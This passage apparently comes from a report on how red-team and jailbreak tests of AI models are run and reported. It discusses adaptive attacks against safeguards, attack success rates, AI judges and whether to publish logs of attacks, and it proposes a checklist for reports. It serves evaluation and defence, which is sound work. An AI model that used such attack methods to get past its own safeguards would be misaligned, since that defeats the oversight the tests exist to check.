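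None of this justifies attacking a bare model and writing as if the product had failed, a practice Wang and colleagues criticise. It does suggest that a developer can run the less demanding tests on every new version of the model, look closer when the results change, and save the more demanding adaptive attacks for the product it intends to release.

### What a report has to state

Reporting standards for these tests are recent. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments, and its full technical report includes a review of the work against that standard. Feffer and colleagues propose questions for before, during and after an exercise. The questions cover which version of the model the testers will use, what guardrails are in place, whether the testers' resources realistically match an attacker's, and what they will publish.

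Together with the work on comparing attack success rates, these suggest a minimum that a reader needs:

- the exact version of the model, and the date of the test
- every part that was on, off or replaced, including the system prompt, tools, memory and reasoning setting
- the attacker the test represents, and any access the testers had that this attacker would lack
- what counted as success, who or what judged it, and how often the judge was wrong
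- the number of targets and of attempts at each, and whether the rate counts attempts or targets
- whether the attacks were fixed or adapted to the safeguards, and how much effort went into adapting them
- how often the same version refused harmless requests
- what happened when the testers restored the missing parts, or a statement that they didn't try

Leaving out any one of these can mislead a reader, as with the two jailbreaks that had very unequal numbers of tries and PromptGuard's apparent success at blocking attacks.

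The judge is often the least documented item. More than half of the tools that CSET examined use an AI model to score responses. None had a built-in way for people to do the scoring, and CSET found nothing in the documentation about how reliable the automatic scores are. A developer can partly make up for this by having people check a sample of the scores. DeepSeek did this and found that human assessors agreed with its judge more than 95% of the time.

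CSET also distinguishes summary statistics from full logs of prompts and responses. A single percentage makes models easy to compare, but a reader can't check it or calculate anything else from it. With a log of which prompts succeeded against the model and which passed the filter, anyone could calculate the share that did both instead of guessing it from two separate percentages.

Publishing such a log could also give working attacks to the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Feffer and colleagues accept that a team may withhold or delay details but ask it to justify doing so. For each attempt, a developer could publish only the category of request and whether each layer stopped it. Readers could then see whether the layers fail on the same attempts without seeing the prompts.
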